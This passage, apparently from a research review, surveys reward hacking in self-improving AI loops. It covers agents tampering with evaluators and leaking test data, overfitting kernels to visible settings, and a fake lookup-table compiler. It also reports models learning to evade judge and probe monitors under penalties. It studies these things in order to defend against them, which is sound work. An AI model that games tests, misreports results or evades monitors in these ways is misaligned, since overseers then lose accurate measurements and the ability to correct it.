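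A log of which program opened which file, and when, can reveal data leakage, the use of test data or answers during training. Leakage can happen without any edit to the scoring code, so comparing hashes will not detect it. The log has to come from outside the candidate's code, or the candidate can disable it as version 114 disabled the markers.

### The barriers alone and together

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well these barriers stop evaluator tampering and data leakage. Agents had to improve machine learning programs that predicted credit risk, classified small images, or told positive sentences from negative ones. Each attempt used a fresh workspace containing the training code, the evaluation code and the data, and the agent could edit any file.

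Atinafu and Cohen tested two defences. A scoring lock calculated the score with untouched copies of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace. A read ban denied the training program access to the test data and recorded every attempt to open it. They first ran scripted attacks that always tried both forms of cheating, 120 times per arrangement with each of two language models. They then ran ordinary agents whose prompt asked only for a better score, 240 times per arrangement with each model. The results were the same for both models.

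| Defence | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents compromised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring lock only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Read ban only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results follow almost directly from the design, because editing the local copy cannot change a score that comes from a copy the agent can't touch. The experiment confirms that the defences worked as built and that neither can replace the other. For the combined defence, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attacks' success rate is 0 to 3 per cent, but it applies only to the scripted attacks. Atinafu and Cohen excluded escapes from the operating system's controls. They also note that their log can miss a file if the training program starts another program to read it.

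The ordinary agents are more informative because nobody told them to cheat. The logs recorded no attempts to read test data during training, but they recorded attempts to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the main evaluation file as an attempt, so some of these edits may have been harmless. They also used two agent designs, each in half of the episodes. The rate was exactly one half for both models, as it would be if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old, so the rate is weak evidence of what a current agent would do.

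Under the scoring lock, the ordinary agents' median running time rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. For control agents that changed nothing, the two defences together added only about 2 per cent, and the detectors raised no false alarms. With neither defence, the workspace's score and the trusted score disagreed in seven of 120 control episodes with one model and four of 120 with the other. Atinafu and Cohen called these cases inconclusive because no one had edited the evaluator or read the test data. A small mismatch between the two scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

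### Reading the edits

Barriers require a fixed line between what the loop may and may not edit. That line is hard to draw when the loop is improving the harness itself, because a harness legitimately controls how long to run, what to retry and what to log. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine edited code that it was allowed to change in most other ways. A person or program therefore has to review the edits.

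Wang and colleagues classify each case of tampering by where in the loop it occurs and which of seven obligations it breaks. They divide the loop into five roles, which match the stages named earlier: execution, evaluation, selection, recording, and propagation, which passes versions, records or memory on to later rounds. The obligations are conditions that must hold whatever else an edit does. The breaches in this table come from the invented coding agent.

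| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the claim based on it | A repair counts as correct if the program merely starts |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | The results file reads 100 after 60 repairs |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Failed tasks run again until they pass, although the rules allow one attempt |
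| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within their permitted limits | The agent opens the file of expected answers |
| Protected artefact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | An edit changes one of the customer's tests |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right source and version | A candidate's record contains the incumbent's score |
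| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Crashed tasks drop out of the average |

The classification helps an auditor look for problems outside the scoring script. For example, an edit might leave the evaluation code intact but overwrite a correctly calculated score before the harness saves it. That edit breaks representational fidelity in the recording role.

To test whether language models can spot such edits, Wang and colleagues created examples with known answers. They took real changes from runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and two other systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Each pair consists of a tampering edit and a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. For example, one version of a line might save the measured accuracy in a tidier format, while the other saves 1.0 instead. The same model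 writes both edits, which makes it harder for an auditor to score well by recognising the style of inserted code.

In one test, the auditor received the whole change and the line numbers of a suspect edit, and had to decide whether the edit was tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4 per cent correct, compared with 49.6 per cent for random guessing. In a harder test, closer to a real audit, the auditor had to find the tampering without line numbers. Recall is the share of tampering edits the auditor found, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inserted edits it flagged.

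| Auditor | Recall | False alarms | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Small Qwen model trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small Qwen model found most of the tampering, but only by flagging nearly everything, so recall is meaningless by itself. Even the strongest auditors often gave the wrong reason. Sol named the correct obligation for 61 per cent of the tampering edits, and Opus 5 named the correct role for 53 per cent.

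An auditor's value depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits are tampering. At Luna's rates, the auditor finds about 37 of them and also flags about 60 of the 950 harmless edits, so roughly three in five flags are wrong. A loop that rejected every flagged edit would lose many real improvements. It would be better to pass the flagged edits to a stronger auditor or a person, or to run the version again without them and compare the scores.

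### What the audit found in real runs

Wang and colleagues then had Luna, the cheap and fairly accurate auditor, read the changes from the published runs of five systems. In ADAS, a fixed program designs new agents in code, and AFlow searches for better sequences of model calls. HyperAgents has the inherited certificate fault described earlier. ScientistOne does automated research. It does not evolve its harness, but its agents can edit the workspace where they do their tasks.

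| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These percentages are based on Luna's flags and aren't corrected for its errors, so false alarms alone could produce percentages this high. Luna flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless inserted edits, but a real change usually contains many edits, and a single flag is enough to count the whole iteration. If a change contains n harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ, or about 48 per cent for ten edits. By the same formula, three harmless edits per change would be enough to produce AFlow's rate, 15 would produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and 29 would produce that of ADAS.

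The number of findings per iteration gives a rough test of this explanation. ADAS averaged 1.12 findings per iteration. If these were independent false alarms at 6.3 per cent per edit, about 31 per cent of the iterations should have had no findings, but only 15 per cent had none. For HyperAgents, the expected share was 38 per cent and the observed share was 26 per cent. In both systems, the findings are spread too evenly for random errors. More likely, many iterations contained the same kind of edit and Luna flagged it each time, rightly or wrongly. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the expected share was 30 per cent and the observed share was 37 per cent, a difference that random false alarms could produce if some changes were much longer than others.

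The false-alarm rate on real code may also differ from the rate in the test. The harmless inserted edits were designed to resemble tampering, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits. But the test ignored any flags outside the inserted lines. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so some iterations without findings may contain tampering. The true rates could be lower or higher than those in the table, and the ranking of the systems may partly reflect how much code each one changes per iteration.

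Even when an audit finding is correct, the system's improvement may still be real, because an edit can break a record-keeping obligation without affecting the score. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, while the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent. That gain is hard to explain by tampering with SWE-bench scores. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Their result is compatible with the audit, since tampering as Wang and colleagues define it requires no malice.

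The types of findings differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, recording was the largest group, at 30 per cent, and in ADAS, 42 per cent concerned execution. If these classifications are roughly right, protecting only the scoring script would still allow much of the tampering. But Luna identified the correct role for only 40 per cent of the inserted tampering edits, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

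Wang and colleagues also traced how long findings lasted by following the best agent in each run back through its parents and counting the findings still present in its code. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The records from ADAS were too incomplete to reconstruct the ancestry. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings appeared within the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of up to 20 iterations accumulated few findings, and several of AFlow's best agents had none.

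This is direct evidence that flagged code persists, but not that the loop selects for it. At an average of 1.18 findings per change, three ordinary changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine would add about 3.5 findings even without selection. Comparing the best agents' ancestors with versions that left no successful descendants would test whether tampering helps a version win. Either way, this persistence is a reason to audit early, because removing an edit after 80 iterations may break later code that depends on it.

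### Watching a model while it trains

Some loops change the model itself through training, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights. An auditor can't search these for a line that writes "100" to a file, as they could with a code edit, so they have to judge the model's attempts at its tasks instead.

Xiaomi used a second model to audit coding attempts while training the MiMo-V2.6 models by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained makes 16 attempts at each task, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. On most of the coding tasks, the second model examines the attempts together when some passed the tests and others failed. If it confirms that a passing attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the system calculates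 the average.

Suppose eight of the 16 attempts pass, and two of those eight copied a leaked repair. With no audit, the average reward is 0.5, and every passing attempt is 0.5 above it. If the auditor catches both hacks, the average falls to 0.375. The six honest repairs are then 0.625 above the average and the two hacks are 0.375 below it, so training discourages copying. If the auditor catches only one hack, the average is 0.4375 and the undetected hack is 0.5625 above it, so training encourages that hack slightly more than it would have with no audit.

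According to Xiaomi, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the training of both models. This is encouraging, but the figure includes only hacks that the auditor detected, so it would also stay low if the model learned to hide them. Each training step involved about 25,000 attempts, so a rate of 2 per cent would still mean 500 hacks per step. Xiaomi also audited attempts offline throughout training and used what it found to close further gaps in the environments. Closing a gap has an advantage over penalising its use, because the model can't learn to hide a hack that is no longer possible.

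Xiaomi's separate audits also found subtler problems. Models trained without the second model's comparisons increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Models trained with the comparisons tended to write smaller, more precise fixes. Some of these behaviors are plainly reward hacking even though they involve no leaked answer, but Xiaomi doesn't report how often they occurred.

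### Whether penalties teach concealment

Wong and colleagues tested whether a model learns to evade a monitor that penalises it. They reused the run_tests() loophole and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with ten training runs per condition. The monitor was either a larger language model that judged the answers or a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity. When flagged answers simply received a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

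The models had learned to evade both monitors. When the judge was the monitor, more hacked answers included reassuring additions: the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge made slightly more mistakes on answers with either feature, but the correlations were tiny (about −0.03), so no single trick explains its failure. When the probe was the monitor, the models first settled on hacks that it had never recognised. Later their internal activity also shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The models had no access to the probe's workings and learned to evade it from the penalties alone.

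A monitor's accuracy can determine whether hacking earns more than honest work. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flagged answer loses 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time. A hack earns 3.5 points and loses an average of 2.7, which leaves 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, so it earns an average of 1.55 and loses 0.3 to false alarms, which leaves 1.25. Honest work earns more at this accuracy, but hacking earns more once accuracy falls below about 82.5 per cent. A monitor can start above that level and fall below it as the model learns which hacks the monitor misses.

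To separate accuracy from evasion, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases. These monitors did at least as well as probes and judges of the same or higher initial accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work during training. Four judges scored about equally before training, but the more capable ones performed better afterwards. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with the weaker Qwen3 235B.

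Keeping a second judge out of training and using it only for audits helps less than one might hope. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, much as the graders in the previous section shared a bias.

Weak or rare penalties did not stop the hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but were associated with more evasion of the probe. With the strongest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, 40 per cent of the runs degenerated. In those runs, the models evaded the probe and almost all their answers were wrong.

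Another option is screening, which drops flagged answers from training without penalising them. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in internal activity, although models still found hacks that the probe did not detect. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. Some hacking can remain even when screening is perfect. *Steering RL Training*, which used only three runs per condition, tested screening with a monitor that had access to the right answers, and 0.9 per cent of the trained models' answers were still hacks. Screening had removed the successful hacks but not the correct answers that also replaced run_tests(), so the models kept replacing the function. Penalising answers flagged by the same monitor reduced the rate to about zero.

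Concealment can also develop while the hacking rate stays low, so a developer who tracks only that rate would miss it. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples of this hack from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the models did not start hacking, and their internal activity did not shift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the models' internal activity shifted as much as it had with the poorer probe.

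Penalties sometimes work. They were tested on two other tasks with changes based on the earlier findings: more sensitive monitors, easier training problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both kinds of monitor reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In short biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, the improved judge cut the rate by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged later. Making the task easier also reduced hacking without any monitor. Hacking emerged in 60 per cent of unmonitored runs on the easiest set of programming problems, compared with all of them on the hardest.

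These experiments used one small model that did not write out its reasoning, so larger models may be better at evading monitors or have less need to. The results are also relevant to audits of harness edits. Luna read finished runs, so none of the five systems had been selected for getting edits past it. A loop that rejects flagged edits and asks for new ones would favour edits that Luna misses, even if the proposer never sees Luna's reasons. In such a loop, Luna's recall of 74.9 per cent on inserted edits would probably overstate the share it catches.

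## Testing on cases the search never sees

A candidate can raise its score without touching the scoring code by improving on the tested cases while doing no better, or worse, on others. The lookup tables in the hypothetical coding agent did this. A held-out test uses different cases, so gains that depend on the development tasks tend to shrink or disappear.

### A search for faster programs

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this problem with kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up kernels for 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each run started with a working kernel and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model proposed a rewrite, which replaced the current kernel if it scored higher.

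The score combined results from three settings, such as three problem sizes. After each round, the model received three facts about the kernel at each setting: whether its results were correct, its run time, and the fraction of the hardware's maximum speed it reached. The score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any result was wrong. Doubling the speed at any one setting raises the score by 26 per cent, so the loop rewards whichever speed-up is easiest.

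After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel at a hidden setting, with a new size, different mathematical parameters or differently distributed data. The instructions required the kernel to read its settings at run time and work in general, and Gallego never prompted the models to game the test.

Gallego counted a run as a win if the score rose to at least 1.05 times that of the starting kernel. Of the 65 completed runs, 53 were wins, but 16 of these wins (30 per cent) failed to transfer to the hidden setting. A win failed to transfer if the kernel gave wrong results at that setting or ran at less than 1.05 times the starting kernel's speed. Ten of the 16 were slower than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results. If the wins were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 20 to 44 per cent. The true uncertainty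 is larger because the runs shared tasks and used a single type of chip.

### Four ways to fit a known test

In nine of the 16 failures, the model had tuned the kernel for the tested settings and neglected the rest. One task was a step in a type of cryptographic proof, with a parameter d that was 2 at every visible setting and 3 at the hidden one. Opus 4.7's kernel had this structure:

```
if (d == 2u) {
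    // three multiplications, arranged by hand
} else {
    // general method, never tuned
}
```

The visible score rose by a factor of 8.14, but at the hidden setting the kernel ran at 0.90 times its starting speed. The model's note described d = 2 as "the benchmark case".

Code can be narrowly tuned to the visible settings without a branch that checks for them. On another task, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small table for each thread (one of the processor's parallel strands of work). The kernel used the routine three times per thread at the visible settings and ran 2.10 times as fast as before. At the hidden setting, it used the routine 15 times per thread, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original.

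In two failures, the untested part of the kernel was wrong. For a statistical simulation with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions, Opus wrote a separate version for each size and sent everything else to the last one:

```
if (D == 8)       run_8();
else if (D == 16) run_16();
else              run_32();
```

The hidden test had 24 dimensions, so the kernel ran the 32-dimensional version and gave wrong results. In the other case, Gemini used a wrong constant in arithmetic that only the hidden setting needed. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its kernel for that task was 27.2 times as fast as the original at the hidden setting.

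A third type of gaming passed the hidden test. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and Gemini's kernel for one of them, a hash function, contained a branch for exactly those values:

```
if (msg_bytes == 32 && rate_bytes == 168 && out_bytes == 256) {
    // fast version for the hidden test
```

This kernel was 15.7 times as fast as the original on the hidden test. Gallego found four kernels of this type and counted them among the 37 wins that transferred.

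The last type, with three failures, fits the statistics of the test data. One cryptographic task involved adding points into many buckets. The visible data spread the points evenly, while the hidden data put about 38 per cent of them into one bucket. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one lane, a parallel worker in the processor:

```
for each point in this lane's bucket:
    add the point
```

The lanes share the work when the data is evenly spread. On the hidden data, most lanes wait for the one with the full bucket, and the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus made the same assumption in a different design, and its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18. The 1.18 result still counted as a successful transfer because it was above 1.05, although most of the gain was lost.

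### Harmless limits and uncertain labels

The remaining two failures came from hardware limits, not gaming. Opus made a wave simulation 1.26 times as fast at the visible settings, but at the hidden size the starting kernel already ran at 97 per cent of the hardware's limit. No rewrite could have made it more than 1/0.97, or about 1.03, times as fast, which was too little to pass. In the other case, the time needed to move data through memory limited all three models' kernels to about the starting speed. Developers can detect this problem before a search by measuring how close the starting program is to the hardware's limit on the hidden test.

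Excluding the two harmless cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26 per cent) failed because of gaming or overfitting. Including the four kernels that used leaked settings raises the total to 18, or 34 per cent. A language model assigned these labels under written rules and had to cite code and measurements for each label. Gallego then reviewed them. A second model, which did not see the first one's labels, agreed on 15 of 21 kernels. It classified two of the three statistical failures as harmless noise.

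Gallego also repeated three of the Opus runs. In the proof task with the parameter d, Opus wrote a kernel with no branch for d = 2 but neglected the arithmetic that the hidden setting used, and the kernel again ran at about 0.89 times the original speed there. In the multiplication task, the win did not recur. Which shortcut appears therefore depends partly on chance, and one repeat per task is too few to estimate how often shortcuts appear.

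### Removing the leaked setting

To test whether the leaks had caused the tailored branches, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the hidden setting removed. With the leak, four of the nine final kernels had a branch made for the hidden setting, and all four branches disappeared without the leak.

One new branch appeared in a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote, which had fast code for several digest widths (output lengths of a hash function), including the hidden width of 32 bytes. A public standard uses that width, so the model could have anticipated it without a leak. The kernel was tuned for every width and ran 20.8 times as fast as the original on the hidden test.

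The effect on the hidden scores is much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Gallego emphasises a task where GPT-5.5's speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the leak, and concludes that the leak had concealed a failure to generalise. But on the same task, Opus went from wrong results to a speed-up of 2.29, and Gemini's speed-up rose from 0.54 to 2.17. With one run per condition, any of these changes could be luck. The experiment gives good evidence that leaks produce tailored branches, but shows little about how much they inflate hidden scores.

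### When specialising is legitimate

Engineers often write fast code for common inputs and slower code for rare ones. Whether this improves a program depends on how often users need each. Suppose a share p of a user's jobs have d = 2, the rest resemble the hidden setting, and each takes the starting kernel equally long. With Opus's kernel, the average time relative to the original is

p/8.14 + (1 − p)/0.90.

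This is less than 1 when p is above about 0.11, so the kernel saves time overall if at least one job in nine has d = 2. By the same calculation, the kernel with the multiplication table saves time overall only if at least about 79 per cent of jobs resemble the visible settings. The simulation that gives wrong results for 24 dimensions has no such break-even point, because speed doesn't make up for a wrong answer.

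Specialising for the tested settings is fair if they match the work the system is meant for. In this study they did not, because the instructions asked for general kernels. Gallego objects to listing the known settings and tuning only the tested ones, not to the listing itself. On a hashing task, Opus wrote branches for all three announced sizes and tuned each equally, and the kernel was 1.06 times as fast at the hidden size. Developers can avoid later arguments by writing down, before the search, which cases the system must handle and how much each one matters.

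### Choosing a hidden case

A hidden setting must be hard to guess as well as absent from the instructions. If it comes from a short public list, such as the standard parameters of a cipher, a few branches can cover the whole list. If developers instead draw a problem size at random from 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with branches for ten specific sizes has at most a one in 10,000 chance of covering the one drawn. Gallego proves a version of this argument for branches that name particular settings. The proof doesn't cover a branch for a whole range of sizes, or a method that assumes evenly spread data. Gallego also derives a bound on how far leaked feedback can inflate a score.

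Testing on hidden sizes that were not powers of two worked well in practice. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had special code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and testing at 192 and 1,536 exposed them. The bucket kernels had no suspicious branch to find, but changing the distribution of the data exposed them.

The hidden test should measure the quality that the loop is meant to improve. Eight of the nine narrowly tuned kernels gave correct results at the hidden setting but ran more slowly than the original, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone. Gallego recommends a text search for branches on setting values as a quick first check, but this search would not have found the multiplication table or the wrong constant.

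Gallego also argues that written rules don't help. The instructions for the proof task forbade fixed values of d in the code, and Opus technically complied by reading d at run time and then branching on it, which defeated the rule's purpose. This one example doesn't establish the general claim, because the study did not compare runs with and without such rules or test a rule against neglecting other settings.

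### Gains that disappear in use

Another type of held-out test puts a component into the larger system it is meant for. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI measured how often gains carried over to held-out tests. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, a set of kernels for machine learning, the agent saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers measured how fast a model trained with that kernel in place. On ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the researchers scored its solutions on the full hidden set. Three language models each worked for 100 steps per task, with three runs in each condition.

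In 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 per cent of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

The KernelBench rate probably overstates gaming. If a kernel accounts for 2 per cent of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 1 per cent. Measurement noise could easily hide a gain that small, and the researchers counted any speed-up of 1.0 or less on the hidden test as hacking. Such a kernel does little for that training job, but the agent may have achieved exactly what the visible test measures.

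The researchers also tried self-critique, which they called retrospection. At certain steps, the model read the history of its search and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it suspected so, later prompts included its warning. The table gives the hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

| When self-critique took place | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
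| With probability 0.10 at each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With probability 0.15 at each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With probability 0.20 at each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Hacking fell by 17 points with self-critique at a probability of 0.15, but self-critique had no apparent effect at 0.10 or 0.20, so chance may explain much of the pattern. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest hacking rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench, so these results don't support relying on self-critique. The model also had no new evidence, since it judged its search from the same visible scores that had misled it.

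### Testing features together

The Weco team replaced this study with a larger one on building whole programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to the kernel at the core of an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test might use all three in one query.

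Zhao and colleagues defined the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The coding agent Claude Code had an average gap of about 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods. Weaker models had larger gaps, and longer searches did not reliably reduce them. Gaps also tended to grow with program size. Their 90th percentile, the level that only the largest tenth exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

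One agent, Codex, produced a fake compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The fake compiler looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search used only the visible score, so it selected the fake compiler.

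Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out tests because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the agent may have lacked the skill to finish the work.

SpecBench's own case study shows why the gap between visible and held-out scores needs careful interpretation. It tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had optimised it for the visible tests, so fitting those tests cannot explain the gap. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The compiler's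 makers had used a suite of over 900 programs, all of them valid, and SpecBench's visible tests also appear to have covered little beyond valid programs. Some of the gap in other runs may likewise arise because the held-out tests are harder or different. A small gap can mislead too, because a program that fails both sets of tests has a gap of zero.

Adding combined features to the visible tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. Better visible tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but the score doesn't reward it.

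### Promoting on a score the agent cannot see

If the search had chosen between the two compilers by a hidden score, it would have kept the real one. AIDE², the loop that rewrites a research agent, uses hidden scores. Each task has a public score, which the research agent sees while it works, and a private score on data it never sees. The agent submits one solution per task, and Srikanth and colleagues average the private scores of these solutions to get the grade that decides promotion.

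The two scores often disagreed. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the incumbent, so a loop that used public scores might have promoted them. Some of these rejections could have been mistakes, because the private grades were noisy too.

The proposer uses the grades of all earlier versions to write the next one, so the grades are still development scores. The seven promotions came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. By the end, the agent divided its work among five drafting strategies, favouring those that had done well while still trying the others. Every five steps, it also gave the best solution so far to a different strategy. It worked from short summaries of its history and read its recent error messages only when errors were common. None of these changes is specific to one task, so they could plausibly help on others.

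Srikanth and colleagues tested this on four external benchmarks that had not influenced the run: ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions), FML-Bench (research code to improve), and a task to improve a physics-based weather model. The table gives mean scores with one standard error, and higher is better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | Weather model | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
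| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After five promotions | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After seven promotions | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than 2.5 standard errors on every benchmark, which is strong evidence that the run as a whole improved the agent. The evidence for individual promotions is weaker. Between the fifth and seventh promotions, only the ALE-Bench score changed by more than one standard error. The final agent clearly beat the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench, but its advantage on FML-Bench was negligible. Its advantage on the weather model comes from three runs of a single task.

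Srikanth and colleagues measured the fall in hacking described earlier, from 55 to 32 per cent, on KernelBench tasks. They used each optimised kernel in training a language model or an image model, giving 38 pairs of kernel and training job. They counted a pair as a hack if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but then crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The number of hacks fell from 21 to 12. The human-engineered agent had 15, but a difference of three pairs could easily be chance.

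Like the measure in the earlier KernelBench study, this one may count a legitimate improvement to a minor kernel as a hack. A kernel that shows no speed-up in isolation never counts as a hack, so an agent could also have a lower hack rate because it improved fewer kernels.

One change to the final agent affected the scoring itself. The held-out scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The evolved agent included a patch that prevented this, and described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair because the agent fixed the fault when it could have exploited it.

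The repair may well have made that task's score more accurate. But it also means a candidate could influence its own private grade, which separating public and private scores should have prevented. A candidate with the patch could score higher than an incumbent without it, even if both solved the same number of cases. A fair comparison would apply the repair outside the loop and then grade both versions again. The candidate's influence over its own grade is another reason the external benchmarks are better evidence of improvement.

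All five authors work for Weco AI, which builds research agents, including the human-engineered one, which is in production use. The company therefore has an interest in showing that such agents can improve themselves, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### What a finite test leaves out

Every test in this section measures some qualities and omits others. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that this makes some reward hacking inevitable. They adapt a result from economics about employees who neglect duties their employer does not measure.

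In their model, a task has N qualities that matter, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. Let wᵢ be the true value of quality i and rᵢ its weight in the reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the reward, instead of the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

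- measured qualities: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- unmeasured qualities: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The unmeasured qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true values. Since the agent's total effort is fixed, it puts less into them than is ideal, which makes the overall result worse.

For the invented coding agent, suppose working repairs and readable repairs matter equally, so both true values are 1. The tests measure only whether repairs work, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for working repairs and 0.5 for readable ones. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on making repairs work and 20 per cent on making them readable. An equal split would be best, but the agent's split loses only about 5 per cent of the total value, so an inevitable distortion can still have a small effect.

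The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but some of them are doubtful for self-improvement loops. One is that effort on one quality does not improve the others. An agent that learns to understand a program better may write repairs that are both more reliable and easier to read, even if the tests reward only reliability.

The theorem also holds total effort fixed and compares an agent with an ideal one that has the same resources, whereas a promotion compares a candidate with the incumbent. If a candidate gets twice as much out of each unit of effort, its total value in the example rises by about 41 per cent. It still neglects readability, but it is better than the old version would have been even with an ideal division of effort. The theorem therefore does not imply that a loop's improvements are false.

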